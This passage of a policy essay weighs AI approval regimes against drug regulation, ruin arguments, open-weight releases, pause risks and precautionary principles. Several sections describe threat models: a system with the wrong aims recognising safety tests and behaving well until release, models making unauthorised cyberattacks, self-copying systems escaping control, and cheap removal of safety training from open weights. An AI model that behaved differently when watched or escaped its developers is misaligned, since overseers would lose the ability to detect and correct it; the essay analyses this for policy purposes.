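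How much the distinction matters depends on whose interests count. On the impersonal view, extinction is far worse than the same number of deaths spread over time because it also prevents all future lives. On the person-affecting view, only people who already exist matter, so extinction amounts to about eight billion early deaths. That would still be a huge loss, averaging around 40 years of life per person. But all of those people were going to die eventually, and a person-affecting critic can fairly ask why the survival of institutions should matter beyond what it does for those people.

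### A hundred drugs and a hundred AI systems

Suppose an agency approves a hundred drugs, each with a 1 per cent chance of killing 10,000 people. The expected toll is 100 × 0.01 × 10,000, or 10,000 deaths. The actual toll will probably be of that order, since the chance of more than three such disasters is under 2 per cent. The agency survives each disaster and doctors then know what to look for, so the next drug gets a better test.

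Now suppose the agency approves a hundred AI systems, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of causing human extinction. Humanity survives the whole series only if it survives every release:

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

That leaves a 63 per cent chance of extinction. The chance of at least one drug disaster is also 63 per cent, but after a drug disaster the series goes on and the losses add up, so the agency can judge each drug on its own merits. Extinction would end the series, so the agency has to consider the combined risk of all the systems. To keep the total risk from a hundred systems below 1 per cent, it would have to hold each one to a risk of about 1 in 10,000.

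The figure of 63 per cent depends on the risks being independent and constant, and they may be neither. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the usual way of training these systems is unsafe. If it is unsafe, each release has a 10 per cent chance of causing extinction, and if it is safe, no release does. The first release still carries a risk of 1 per cent, but the total over a hundred releases is about 10 per cent, and nearly nine-tenths of that comes from the first twenty. If instead each system carries half the risk of the one before, starting from 1 per cent, the total never exceeds about 2 per cent.

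The risk could also rise from one AI system to the next, because companies are trying to make each one more capable than the last, whereas drugs have no such trend. The example shows that a risk that looks acceptable once may not be acceptable as a policy, unless safety progress reduces it quickly. It doesn't show that a long series of AI releases must end badly.

### The ruin argument

The best-known version of this reasoning is in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014), which takes the idea of ruin from gambling and insurance. A gambler who loses everything can't keep betting, however good the next bet would have been. If he repeatedly takes a small chance of losing everything, he will almost certainly be ruined eventually.

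Taleb and colleagues go further, arguing that permanent harm is infinite and that any chance of it, however small, is therefore an infinite expected loss. No finite benefit can outweigh that, so they say weighing costs against benefits stops making sense. They conclude that people must treat "any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable".

They apply this only to harm that can spread through a whole system. They count thalidomide and Vioxx as local disasters, along with an accident at a nuclear power station, provided there aren't too many stations. They put genetically modified (GM) crops in the dangerous class because the crops can breed with wild plants, and nobody could then separate the two. By the same test, an AI system that could copy itself from computer to computer would belong in that class at least as clearly as GM crops do.

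The usual objection is that ordinary life carries small risks of ruin too, such as being killed by a car while crossing the road. Taleb and colleagues reply that people look before they cross, that one pedestrian's death doesn't cause anyone else's, and that other pedestrians may learn from it.

That answer is good for a pedestrian but weaker for humanity, which also takes small risks with its own survival. An airliner might carry the virus that starts a pandemic nobody survives. If that loss is infinite, the expected loss from air travel is infinite too, however small the chance. The expected loss from banning air travel is also infinite, because without it some country might fail to get a vaccine in time. When every option has an infinite expected loss, comparing expected losses can't rank them.

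Taleb and colleagues partly avoid this by treating some risks as practically zero, on the grounds that life has survived trillions of natural variations over three billion years, a record air travel lacks. But somebody still has to decide when a probability is small enough to ignore, which the appeal to infinity was supposed to make unnecessary. It seems better to treat extinction as an extremely large but finite loss. The argument then supports a very strict standard of evidence, and it matters again whether the risk is 1 in 10 or 1 in 10 billion.

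Golden rice, an example Taleb and colleagues use themselves, shows what can go wrong if a product is misclassified as a threat to the whole system. Scientists developed this GM crop to supply vitamin A to poor children. The World Health Organization estimates that lack of the vitamin blinds at least 250,000 children a year and that about half of them die within a year of going blind. Taleb and colleagues call invoking famine to argue for GM crops "deceitful", no different from urging people to play Russian roulette to escape poverty. They note that food can be fortified with the vitamin instead, which is true where fortified food reaches people. Where it doesn't, the children who die for lack of the vitamin are part of the invisible graveyard, and the case for withholding the rice rests on classing it as a threat to the whole system, a classification many plant scientists reject.

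Their point about evidence is stronger. Regulators of ordinary products learn from accidents, but evidence from an extinction would come too late to use.

### A system that might escape

The case for approving drugs more quickly relied on four assumptions: a bad drug would do limited harm, the harm would be detected in time, the drug could be withdrawn, and there would be a basis for comparison. All four hold for most AI products. If a tutoring app is bad, for example, it harms its own pupils, teachers notice, and the company takes it down. The assumptions become doubtful when a system is capable enough to act against its developers.

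Software, unlike a medicine, can spread to machines whose owners never chose it, and how far it could spread would depend on its abilities. A system that could break into networks but couldn't run power stations or pay people would still face limits, and defenders could isolate the affected computers. Nobody knows what level of ability would remove these limits, so a regulator can't say in advance which system would be the first that could do unlimited harm.

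Detecting errors is less reliable for AI systems than for drugs, because an AI system might behave differently in a trial than after release, which a pill can't do. Some models already say during safety tests that they seem to be in a test. A system that had the wrong aims and could recognise tests would have a reason to behave well until release. On the other hand, abilities have so far grown step by step, and developers have caught models doing things nobody authorised. If that continues, clumsy failures should give warning before skilled ones become possible, provided that weaker systems fail in the same ways as stronger ones.

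Withdrawal would work only on copies the developer could reach. An order like the one that made Anthropic switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would not stop a copy running on someone else's computers.

Comparison is the hardest to replace, because there is no second Earth without the new model. Developers can study weaker models, run the new one in simulated networks where it does no damage, and release it in stages. A record of safe releases is also some evidence of safety, though less than people tend to think. To be 95 per cent confident that the risk per release is below 1 per cent, one would need about 300 safe releases in a row, all with the same underlying risk. Companies have released far fewer frontier models than that, and each was a different product.

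### Open weights

A model's weights are the billions of numbers that training produces. When a developer publishes them, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model, change it and pass it on. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its model LLaMA to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them publicly. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but the model stayed in circulation. Many companies have since published weights on purpose.

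Openly releasing an AI model's weights is irreversible. The developer can't recall the model or revoke anyone's access, and others may be able to remove its safety training. In 2023 Pranav Gade and three colleagues undid the safety training of one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200. Some open releases have led to serious harm. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, has reported that offenders use openly released image generators to make sexual images of children. Withdrawing the generators now would achieve little, because the offenders already have copies.

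Even so, nobody has traced a catastrophe to an open model. Police can prosecute the offenders, websites can remove the images, and legislators can outlaw tools made for the purpose. These remedies remain even though the model can't be recalled. An approval authority should therefore ask whether anyone could recall an open model after its release and, if not, whether people could cope with the consequences.

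The record also partly supports the critics of delay. In February 2019 the AI company OpenAI held back the full version of its text generator GPT-2 for fear of misuse, then released it that November without great harm. In hindsight the wait looks overcautious. But GPT-2 could barely stay on topic for a page, so its safe release is weak evidence about the safety of a model that can find flaws in banking software. A model can also become more dangerous after its release, as people learn to train it further or connect it to better tools. The company can respond to such a discovery if the model runs only on its own servers, but not if it has published the weights, so there is good reason to ask for more evidence before publishing weights than before selling access.

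### When delay does lasting damage

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, lists 14 ways in which a pause in AI development, or a campaign for one, could backfire. He offers them as plausible possibilities and doesn't estimate how likely they are. No government has yet tried a general pause, so there is little evidence to check them against. They differ a good deal in how far people could put them right:

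| How a pause could backfire | Could people undo the damage? |
|---|---|
| It comes too early and people lose patience; ignored warnings discredit those who gave them; rules produce paperwork instead of safety; AI companies close ranks against critics; some campaigners turn violent | Mostly, though perhaps not before the next dangerous system arrives |
| It causes a recession and a loss of hope | Yes, over some years |
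| Work moves to secret projects, armies or less careful countries; states cheat on a treaty; rivalry between them grows | Not if one of those projects causes the catastrophe |
| Better chips and algorithms accumulate, so progress is abrupt when the pause ends | Yes, if governments can lift the pause gradually |
| The world stays exposed for longer to dangers that advanced AI might reduce | Not if one of those dangers ends civilisation |
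| Governments build a powerful apparatus to enforce it | Perhaps not, if a single regime controls the whole world |
| It turns into a permanent ban | In law, yes, but not for people who die in the meantime |

The most serious problem for supporters of approval is probably that delay can cause the catastrophe it is meant to prevent, by letting a careless rival take the lead. Suppose a careful company has a system with a 5 per cent chance of causing extinction, and a year's work would cut that to 2 per cent. If there is a probability *q* that a rival whose system carries a 20 per cent risk gets there first during that year, the risk from waiting is 2 + 18*q* per cent, which is lower than 5 only when *q* is below one in six. These numbers are invented, but the same calculation applies to any national approval system that other countries don't copy. It assumes that the first system to arrive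 determines the outcome. If the careful company's release would instead spur the rival on, releasing early doesn't remove the rival's risk.

A pause that stops only the training of large models lets chips build up and improve. In Bostrom's extreme case, the pause lasts until someone can build a superintelligence on consumer equipment, when inspectors could no longer find it. Preventing that would mean restricting chips and research as well, which takes more intrusive policing. Inspectors might need only to check that the largest data centres are idle during a short pause, but over several decades they might have to watch nearly everyone who owns a powerful computer. A worldwide regime with that much power could become permanent, and it is the only item in the table that could end society's ability to correct itself without any AI system or other disaster being involved.

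The argument about ruin also applies to waiting, because each year of delay carries some risk of extinction from other causes. If that risk were 0.1 per cent a year, it would add up to about 1 per cent over ten years and 63 per cent over a thousand, the same as for the hundred AI systems. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, guessed in his book *The Precipice* (2020) that engineered pandemics had a 1 in 30 chance of ending humanity or its prospects within a century. But delaying advanced AI adds to the total risk only to the extent that AI would have reduced these other risks, and AI might increase the risk from pandemics by helping people to design viruses.

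Bostrom rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. Because about 170,000 people already die every day, he compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to risk surgery. His timing model, which counts only existing people, often favours a short pause once a system is ready. The surgery analogy is fair to the people who are dying, but a surgeon operates on one patient, who consents, and if the operation fails, other patients can still choose differently. If a superintelligence escaped control, no one would be left to choose differently, and most people alive would never have agreed to the risk.

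The two sides disagree most about the word "irreversible" when it is applied to a permanent ban. Under Bostrom's 2002 definition, a ban that lasted forever could itself be an existential catastrophe, because it might curtail humanity's potential. He also explains how officials could bring one about unintentionally, by repeatedly postponing a launch the way a swimmer keeps putting off getting into cold water. Those in charge would rarely be very old or very sick, so each generation might prefer to leave the risk to the next. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent this unless one country or an international body controlled the timing.

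Past bans have lasted a long time without being permanent. The United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973, and no president ordered the repeal until June 2025. People who would have flown on those routes in the intervening five decades lost that benefit for good, but engineers could still build the aircraft. An AI ban of the same length would outlast a large share of the people now alive, so it would be close to permanent on the person-affecting view. On the impersonal view it would be a delay, and a small one if the future is long.

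How a pause begins affects whether it can end. Bostrom is least worried about a leading company that uses its lead for extra safety work, since that pause ends when a competitor catches up. He worries more about government bans, particularly those that grow out of a campaign against superintelligence itself, and about global treaties that leave nowhere for the work to continue. He accepts that a rule allowing release once a system meets a safety standard might be better than a ban, but he doubts that officials could write the standard precisely enough, and a standard that no developer could meet would amount to a ban.

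Legislators can reduce that danger with an expiry date. The 1992 law that let the FDA charge companies for faster reviews lapses unless Congress renews it every five years, and each renewal gives critics a chance to reopen the terms. An AI approval law could work the same way, whereas nobody could add an expiry date to an AI system that had already escaped. But an expiry date would not undo a lead that a rival gained in the meantime, and letting the law lapse would be dangerous if the safety problem were still unsolved.

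## The precautionary and proactionary principles

Legislators writing an approval law have to decide what happens while nobody knows whether a product is dangerous. People who disagree about this usually appeal to one of two principles. Under the precautionary principle, a threat of serious harm can justify restricting a product before anyone has proved the harm. Under the proactionary principle, people are free to innovate by default, and anyone who wants to stop them has to justify the restriction and account for what would be lost. Both principles come in several versions, and the mildest precautionary version is quite close to the most careful proactionary one. The invisible-graveyard argument is a much stronger objection to some versions than to others.

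### Weak and strong precaution

The most quoted version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under it, governments facing a threat of "serious or irreversible damage" to the environment may not put off cost-effective measures against that threat merely because they lack "full scientific certainty".

This removes one excuse for inaction but requires little else. A government that thinks a measure would cost more than it is worth can still do nothing, and states need to apply the approach only "according to their capabilities". The same governments accepted in Principle 11 that one country's environmental standards may have an "unwarranted economic and social cost" in another. Citing Rio in arguments about medicines or AI also stretches it, since the text concerns only the environment.

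In January 1998, 32 scientists, philosophers, lawyers and activists agreed on a more demanding version at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. The Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) gives the text. It calls for precautionary measures against any threat of harm to health or the environment, whether or not the threat is serious, even if science has not fully established cause and effect. It also places the burden of proof on "the proponent of an activity" instead of the public. The organisers complained that existing rules gave new products the benefit of the doubt and left victims with the hard task of proving what had hurt them.

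Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, treats Rio as a weak version of the precautionary principle and Wingspread as a strong one. He points to an even stricter text, the 1982 United Nations World Charter for Nature, under which activities should not go ahead while people don't fully understand their possible harms. He accepts the weak versions, because people buy smoke alarms and fasten seat belts without proof that they will need them.

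Opponents tend to overstate the strong version of the precautionary principle. Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst and longtime opponent, wrote in the Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022) that it blocks innovations until their makers prove they will cause no "theoretical harms". That phrase does not appear in the Wingspread text, whose "precautionary measures" could be a warning label or a monitoring scheme. The text also calls for an open process that examines the alternatives. Thierer had conceded in *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything* (2017), also for the Technology Liberation Front, that the principle "is not always as rigid as its critics sometimes suggest".

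Still, the Wingspread text puts the burden of proof on the developer without specifying how much proof is enough, so a hostile official could always ask for more. Drug approval avoids this by combining a strong burden with a fixed standard, so the company knows in advance roughly what kind of trial will be enough.

### More's proactionary principle

Max More, a philosopher and a founder of the transhumanist Extropy Institute, developed the proactionary principle after the institute held a meeting in 2004 to criticise precaution. *The Proactionary Principle* (2005) consists of ten rules. One puts the burden of proof on "those who propose restrictive measures". Others call for treating natural and technological risks alike, estimating the opportunities lost by abandoning a technology, and setting a date to reconsider each decision.

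The proactionary principle's rule on proportionality is its most important one for a possible catastrophe. Under this rule, officials should consider restrictions "only if the potential impact of an activity has both significant probability and severity". If the activity also brings benefits, they should discount the harm according to how feasible it is to adapt. Nobody could adapt to extinction, so the discount would be zero, but extinction would still need a significant probability before officials could consider restrictions.

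More gives priority to "irreversible or persistent impacts over transient impacts", but only when officials are choosing among measures to reduce side effects. Irreversibility doesn't lower his bar for restricting something in the first place. In the same passage he ranks immediate threats above distant ones and more certain threats above less certain ones, and elsewhere he puts "known and proven threats" ahead of "hypothetical risks". Supporters of AI approval could therefore cite one of More's priorities and opponents three.

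Much then depends on the meaning of "significant", which More doesn't define. If a 1 in 20 chance counts, his principle allows restrictions on an AI system that carries a 1 in 20 chance of extinction. If only an observed frequency counts, the principle could never allow restrictions in time to prevent extinction.

This rule is also in some tension with the summary at the top of More's text, which favours measures "proportionate to the probability and magnitude of impacts". A 1 in 10,000 chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800,000 expected deaths, several times the highest estimate for the beta-blocker delay. The summary implies that an official should take that risk seriously, but under the proportionality rule the official may never calculate the expected deaths, because 1 in 10,000 might not be a significant probability.

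More prefers compensation and repair to prohibition. He praises the common law, which makes people pay for injuries they cause in proportion to how foreseeable the risk was. The sociologist Steve Fuller and the lawyer Veronika Lipińska develop a different political version of the idea in *The Proactionary Imperative* (2014). They see calculated risk-taking as central to human progress and want the state to encourage it, with welfare that protects people who take risks and lose. Compensation through the courts and public support both require that someone survive to receive them.

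### Thierer's exception

Thierer calls his position permissionless innovation and equates it with the proactionary principle. The Institute for Policy Innovation's *Permissionless Innovation vs. the Precautionary Principle* defines permissionless innovation as the idea that experimentation "should generally be permitted by default" unless someone makes a compelling case that an invention will bring serious harm. In *Permissionless Innovation*, Thierer predicts that the opposite default would mean fewer services, higher prices and slower growth.

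In the R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview*, he makes an exception, accepting "some sort of variant of the precautionary principle" when the harm is "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, and catastrophic". Because all five conditions must hold, the exception excludes nearly everything that researchers fear from advanced AI. Extinction would be irreversible and catastrophic, but few people think any single release is highly likely to cause it, and even a 1 in 5 chance would not qualify. The danger would also become tangible and immediate only once the system was already out of control.

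Reason's *Beyond Permissionless Innovation* describes a broader exception, under which regulators must make the case that a development "could have irreversible, immediate, and catastrophic consequences". "Could have" is a much lower bar than "highly probable", although the consequences still have to be immediate. In its example, officials could restrict drone flights directly above airport runways without banning commercial drones everywhere else.

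The Reason version is closer to moderate precaution than to the interview version. Someone who believes the interview version should oppose any approval requirement based on extinction risk until the danger is almost certain. Supporters of the Reason version accept that a possible catastrophe can justify such a requirement, and they disagree with moderate precaution only about who has to make the case and how strong it must be.

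Other critics of precaution also rely on the harm being recoverable. The philosopher Muldoon (2019) thinks the principle makes sense for the environment, where damage is hard to reverse, but rejects it for most new technologies because they "aren't creating irreversible damage". That reasoning fits a scooter-hire company, but applying it to a system that might escape control assumes the damage would be reversible, which is the point in dispute.

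### Why strong precaution forbids delay as well

Sunstein objects to strong precaution mainly because it gives no guidance. Every option carries some risk, so a rule against creating risks forbids "every imaginable step, including no step at all".

His example is arsenic in American drinking water. In the worst case, leaving the limit at 50 parts per billion might have killed over 100 people a year. Lowering it to 10 would have cost more than $200 million a year and might have saved as few as six lives a year. But spending on regulation makes people poorer, and poorer people die younger. By the highest estimate he cites, every $7 million of spending causes one death, so the tighter limit could have killed nearly 30 people a year. Some households might also have switched to private wells with more arsenic in them. Sunstein uses these figures, without vouching for them, to show that a person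 determined to avoid every plausible risk can neither tighten the limit nor leave it alone.

He calls the drug lag the most familiar example. Long testing protects patients from bad medicines but also deprives them of good ones, so he asks whether it is more precautionary to require the tests or to skip them. The invisible graveyard is this objection applied to medicine. Econlib (2007) connects the same idea to More's principle, since the progress people never see is as much a loss as the harms they do see.

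A defender of strong precaution could reply that the Wingspread text applies to activities, and that keeping a drug off the market isn't one. Doctors make a similar distinction when they promise to do no harm. But the distinction fits a regulator badly, because forbidding a sale that a company and a patient both want is as much an action as the sale itself. Anyone who wants to give less weight to deaths from delay has to argue for that openly.

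Sunstein also explains why people fail to notice that strong precaution is self-defeating. They mind a loss more than they value an equal gain, they worry about dangers that come easily to mind, and they tend to trust nature. These tendencies explain why people overlook the deaths caused by delays in approving a drug. They apply less neatly to AI, because an extinction that hasn't happened doesn't come easily to mind either, and there are no victims for reporters to write about. Officials who respond to visible victims would probably neglect both the people dying for lack of a better medicine and the people a future AI system might kill.

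The objection shows that a risk on one side isn't enough to decide whether the product should be released, but it doesn't establish that it should be. That decision still requires comparing the risks, which means estimating the harm from a wrong approval.

### Two narrower versions

Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, tries to keep what is sensible in precaution while avoiding the paralysis. He limits the principle to cases where a catastrophe is possible, and recommends precautions against the worst case for three reasons. People sometimes underestimate the expected loss from a true catastrophe. Politicians put off measures whose costs come now and whose benefits come much later. And sometimes nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes.

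His point about politicians is nearly the opposite of the complaint that FDA officials are too cautious. Both can be right, because an FDA reviewer who approves a harmful drug will probably still be in office when the harm appears, while a president who ignores a distant danger probably won't be.

Restricting the precautionary principle to catastrophes removes most of the paralysis, because acting and not acting seldom both risk catastrophe. The principle would no longer apply to the arsenic case. AI is harder because delay might also end in catastrophe, for example by giving a careless rival the lead. When both options have a terrible worst case, Sunstein's principle cannot settle the choice until someone judges which worst case is more likely.

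In a 2006 article, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner started from maximin, a decision rule that selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* illustrates the problem with using it everywhere. If one option yields either 7 or 6 and another yields either 15 or 5, maximin selects the first, because 6 is more than 5, even if the second would almost certainly yield 15.

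Gardiner therefore accepted maximin only under conditions that he adapted from John Rawls, the American political philosopher:

- Nobody can give reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- The decision-makers care relatively little about what they could gain beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable worst cases.

He also required the outcomes to be realistic, so that a fanciful danger doesn't count. Buying house insurance meets these conditions fairly well, because a family can't say how likely a fire is, would hardly miss the premium, and couldn't bear to lose the house.

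The invisible-graveyard argument is a challenge to the condition that there is little to gain. If advanced AI could cure common cancers ten years sooner, waiting would mean giving up something people care about a great deal. A healthy 30-year-old might accept the delay in exchange for protection against catastrophe, but a patient with six months to live would die before the cure arrived.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Jonathan Aldred has defended a different reading of this condition, on which it holds when one outcome is so bad that no gain could make up for it. That makes the condition easier to meet, but it moves the argument into population ethics. On the impersonal view, the loss of every future generation might well outweigh any number of early cures. On the person-affecting view, extinction deprives each living person of the rest of their life,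 and cancer does the same to the people it kills, so it is hard to see why the two losses should not be comparable.

Maximin works when the cautious option guarantees a tolerable minimum, as the insurance policy does. Delaying AI doesn't guarantee one if a rival might release a more dangerous system in the meantime. Then both options have the same worst outcome, extinction, and maximin gives no reason to prefer either. A worldwide approval requirement would come closer to meeting Gardiner's conditions than a national one.

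Minimax regret, another decision rule, fully counts the deaths caused by delay. For each option, an agency works out how much worse the outcome could be, at most, than under the best choice, then picks the option with the smallest gap. Suppose delaying a safe system would lead to a million deaths, while releasing an unsafe one would kill all eight billion people. Wrongly waiting would lose a million more lives than the best choice, and wrongly releasing would lose eight billion more, so the rule favours waiting. The economists Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke argued in 1993 that this rule suits precaution better than maximin does because it counts forgone benefits.

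But minimax regret would favour waiting even if the system had only a one-in-a-trillion chance of being unsafe. Neither rule uses probabilities, so each needs some other way to exclude far-fetched dangers.

*There is no core to precaution* (2009), a reply to Gardiner, rejects the search for one central rule. It draws instead on several precautionary practices from navigation, which it argues match people's intuitions better and cannot be ranked from weak to strong. For example, a ship's captain who is unsure of the depth can slow down and take soundings instead of staying in port or sailing on at full speed.

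### When a danger is too speculative to act on

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies, has made one of the strongest versions of the graveyard argument for AI. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published in October 2023, he wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". He called deaths that AI could have prevented if it had been allowed to exist "a form of murder", and listed the precautionary principle among the movement's enemies. In a June 2023 essay, he had dismissed the idea that AI might decide to kill humanity as a "category error" and complained that supporters of the idea offered no testable hypothesis.

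The word "any" is hard to defend, because slowing down a model that helps people write advertisements would cause few deaths, and slowing down one that would have helped somebody make a virus might save many lives. The charge of murder also depends on the view that failing to save people is as bad as killing them. On that view, an investor who hurries out a system that kills people is at least as guilty as an official who holds back one that would have saved people.

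Andreessen's demand for a testable hypothesis is more serious, but it applies to both sides. Nobody has measured how many lives an unreleased AI system will save. The prediction that it will cure cancer and the prediction that it might escape control both rest on extrapolation from weaker systems and on expert judgement. Anyone who dismisses the danger because no one can quantify it should apply the same standard to the cures.

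The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more careful case in July 2024 on their blog AI Snake Oil. They argued that a forecaster can estimate a probability from similar past events, a well-tested theory or personal judgement. In their view, extinction by AI has no similar past events and no tested theory, so published estimates of its probability are only personal judgements, too unreliable for governments to act on. They also started from the principle that the state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject".

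The law professor Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, replied that this principle would invalidate a large share of existing law, and that governments already act on climate change and pandemics without exact figures. He also thought that people can estimate the risk roughly by breaking it into three steps and multiplying their probabilities. For the three probabilities, a forecaster can look at how quickly AI has overtaken people in narrow fields, how often existing systems have pursued something other than what their makers wanted, and what has happened to species that met a more capable one.

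The combined estimate would be very rough. If someone put the chance of extremely capable AI at 30 per cent, the chance that it would then have the wrong aims at 30 per cent, and the chance that this would lead to extinction at 10 per cent, the combined chance would be about 1 per cent. But if each figure could be three times too high or too low, the combined chance could be anywhere between 1 in 3,000 and 1 in 4. Tokson is right that this is more than nothing, but it is very little to base a law on, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue.

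Tokson's two arguments don't fit together perfectly either. He recommends a maximin strategy, which makes most sense when nobody can estimate the probabilities, but he also defends the estimates. A regulator who trusted them could weigh the expected losses directly and wouldn't need maximin, while one who didn't would have trouble relying on the survey Tokson cites. He reports that most AI experts in that survey gave extinction or something equivalent at least a 10 per cent chance. The largest survey of AI researchers, which Katja Grace and colleagues published in January 2024, found that between 38 and 51 per cent did so, depending on the wording of the question, so "most" is accurate for one wording at best.

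People who think the danger is negligible often compare these arguments to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which an unarmed stranger demands your wallet and claims that he will otherwise destroy the world. You can't be certain that he is lying. If a tiny chance of an enormous loss always justified paying, you would have to pay him and anyone else who made the same threat.

That is a good objection to any principle that counts every possibility of ruin, including the strictest form of the ruin argument. It fits AI less well, because the estimates of AI risk are not tiny. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median specialist gave AI a 3 per cent chance of causing human extinction by 2100. The median among forecasters with strong track records on other questions was 0.38 per cent, or about 1 in 260. These people may all be wrong, but a regulator would have to be almost certain that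 they were to put the risk at one in a million.

Suppose the regulator thinks there is only a 1 in 10 chance that the worried specialists understand the problem, and that if they do, the risk is 10 per cent. Its overall estimate of the risk should then be at least 1 per cent. Disagreement among well-informed people tends to keep such estimates from being tiny, but not automatically. People who fear AI are more likely to go into AI safety, so polling them would exaggerate the risk.

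### What evidence should trigger precaution

Most defenders of precaution accept that a threat must meet some minimum of plausibility to justify precautions. Hopster (2021), a philosopher of technology, notes that Gardiner asks for "realistic outcomes", Henry Shue has an "anti-paranoia requirement", and others borrow the legal maxim that the law doesn't concern itself with trifles.

Hopster thinks the minimum threshold is especially hard to set for precaution. Some defenders want to use the precautionary principle only where nobody can calculate a probability, but they also want to exclude dangers that aren't real possibilities. They have to explain how anyone can tell that a danger passes the threshold without any idea how probable it is.

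The philosopher David Resnik, who has written on precaution in medicine, offers a partial answer, summarised in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He considers a threat plausible if there are scientific arguments for it, for example that it fits what people already know, resembles earlier cases or would explain something. A plausible threat can justify reasonable and cost-effective measures even if nobody can quantify it.

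Physicists have handled a speculative extinction risk in roughly this way. Before the Large Hadron Collider started up near Geneva in 2008, some people feared that it would create a tiny black hole that would swallow the Earth. The fear had a rough mechanism behind it, so the laboratory that runs the collider asked physicists to review it. They pointed out that cosmic rays had been striking the Earth, and much denser stars, with even more energy for billions of years without destroying them. The worry justified a review, the review gave a reason to think the collider was safe before it ran, and the collider went ahead.

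AI developers can't use the cosmic-ray argument, since nothing in nature resembles a superintelligent system. There is some evidence on the separate steps that could lead to catastrophe. Models have carried out cyberattacks that nobody authorised, and some recognise when they are being tested. By Resnik's criteria, this evidence seems enough to make loss of control plausible, unlike the mugger's threat. There is least evidence on the last step, from loss of control to the end of humanity, and its likelihood remains unsettled.

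It seems better to estimate the risk as honestly as possible, and then demand more proof of safety when the possible loss is larger, than to lean towards the gloomier predictions. Montazerhodjat and Lo set different thresholds for different cancers in this way. The German philosopher Hans Jonas instead recommended a "heuristic of fear", which gives bad forecasts more weight than good ones. John Harris and Søren Holm objected that people who systematically discount the evidence on one side will end up with distorted beliefs and may do more harm than good.

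### Three products under each principle

The table applies Rio by analogy to three products, because Rio covers none of them directly. The first is a heart drug, like timolol, that a large trial has shown to save lives. The second is a driving system that has driven tens of millions of miles with far fewer serious crashes than human drivers. The third is a new AI system that its developer wants to release while specialists disagree about whether anyone could keep control of it.

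| Principle | Heart drug | Driving system | AI system of disputed controllability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio | Allow, with affordable checks | Allow, with affordable checks | Doubt is no excuse for skipping affordable checks; whether to delay depends on the cost |
| Wingspread | Allow if the trial counts as proof | Allow if the record counts as proof | Withhold |
| More | Allow, and compensate people it harms | Allow, and compensate people it harms | Restrict only if the probability is "significant" |
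| Thierer, in the interview | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Sunstein's catastrophic-harm version | No catastrophe, so weigh costs and benefits | No catastrophe, so weigh costs and benefits | Guard against the worst case, including the worst case of delay |
| Gardiner | Doesn't apply, since the trial gives probabilities | Doesn't apply, since the mileage gives probabilities | Withhold if release offers little extra and waiting is itself safe |

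The two principles lead to nearly the same verdicts on the drug and the driving system, because the benefit is large and the evidence is good. They differ more on what should have happened earlier. If Thierer's default had applied to heart drugs in the 1970s, a company could have sold a beta-blocker for preventing second heart attacks as soon as it liked, and more patients might have lived. But the company would have had less reason to pay for the trial that showed the drug worked, and a competitor could have sold practolol on the same terms.

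The verdicts on AI depend on the experts' risk estimates. If nearly all the experts put the risk of permanently losing control at one in a billion, every principle except a literal reading of Wingspread would allow the release. If nearly all put it at one in five, More's rule would allow restriction, since that risk is surely significant, and Sunstein and Gardiner would favour restriction unless delay looked just as dangerous. The version Thierer gave in an interview would still favour release.

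Between those extremes, More's rule would allow the system's release and Wingspread's would hold it back, because they place the burden of proof on different sides. The choice also affects whether the experts ever agree. Under an approval requirement, the developer has to pay for the research that might settle the dispute, and it has the system, computers and staff to do it. Under More's rule, critics and public agencies would have to do the research and prove that a system is dangerous, while its developer controls most of the evidence.

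## The option value of waiting

Research can improve an approval decision only if the decision is still open when the results arrive. A regulator that has already released a system nobody can recall gains nothing by finding out that the system was dangerous. The option value of waiting is what the regulator gains by postponing an irreversible approval until it knows more. But waiting also does harm, including the deaths that make up the invisible graveyard, and economists have worked out how to compare that harm with the option value.

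### Why an irreversible step should clear a higher bar

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a society deciding whether to build on a wilderness before it knows how much people will value that wilderness later. If it waits, it can still build next year, but if it builds now, it can't get the wilderness back. So the project's expected benefits should exceed its expected costs by enough to make up for losing the chance to decide later with better information.

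Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached the same conclusion about a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He found that planners who replace every uncertain quantity with its average will choose the irreversible option too often.

Let X be the value, positive or negative, of approving a product next year. A regulator that learns nothing in the meantime has to go by the average, so its choice next year is worth max(E[X], 0), where E means the average over the possibilities. A regulator that will know X by then can approve only when X is positive, so its choice is worth E[max(X, 0)], which is never less than max(E[X], 0). The difference is the quasi-option value, which the OECD's guidance on cost–benefit analysis describes as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

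Arrow and Fisher's argument applies even to a regulator who cares only about average outcomes. Maximin and the "heuristic of fear" give extra weight to bad outcomes, so critics of precaution can dismiss them more easily. Arrow and Fisher's argument supports delay only when the delay produces new information.

### A worked example

Suppose an AI system is safe with probability 0.9. If it is safe, it yields 10 units of benefit in each of two periods, where a unit might be a thousand lives saved. If it is dangerous, releasing it causes a loss of 100 units, and nobody can recall it. Approving it now is worth

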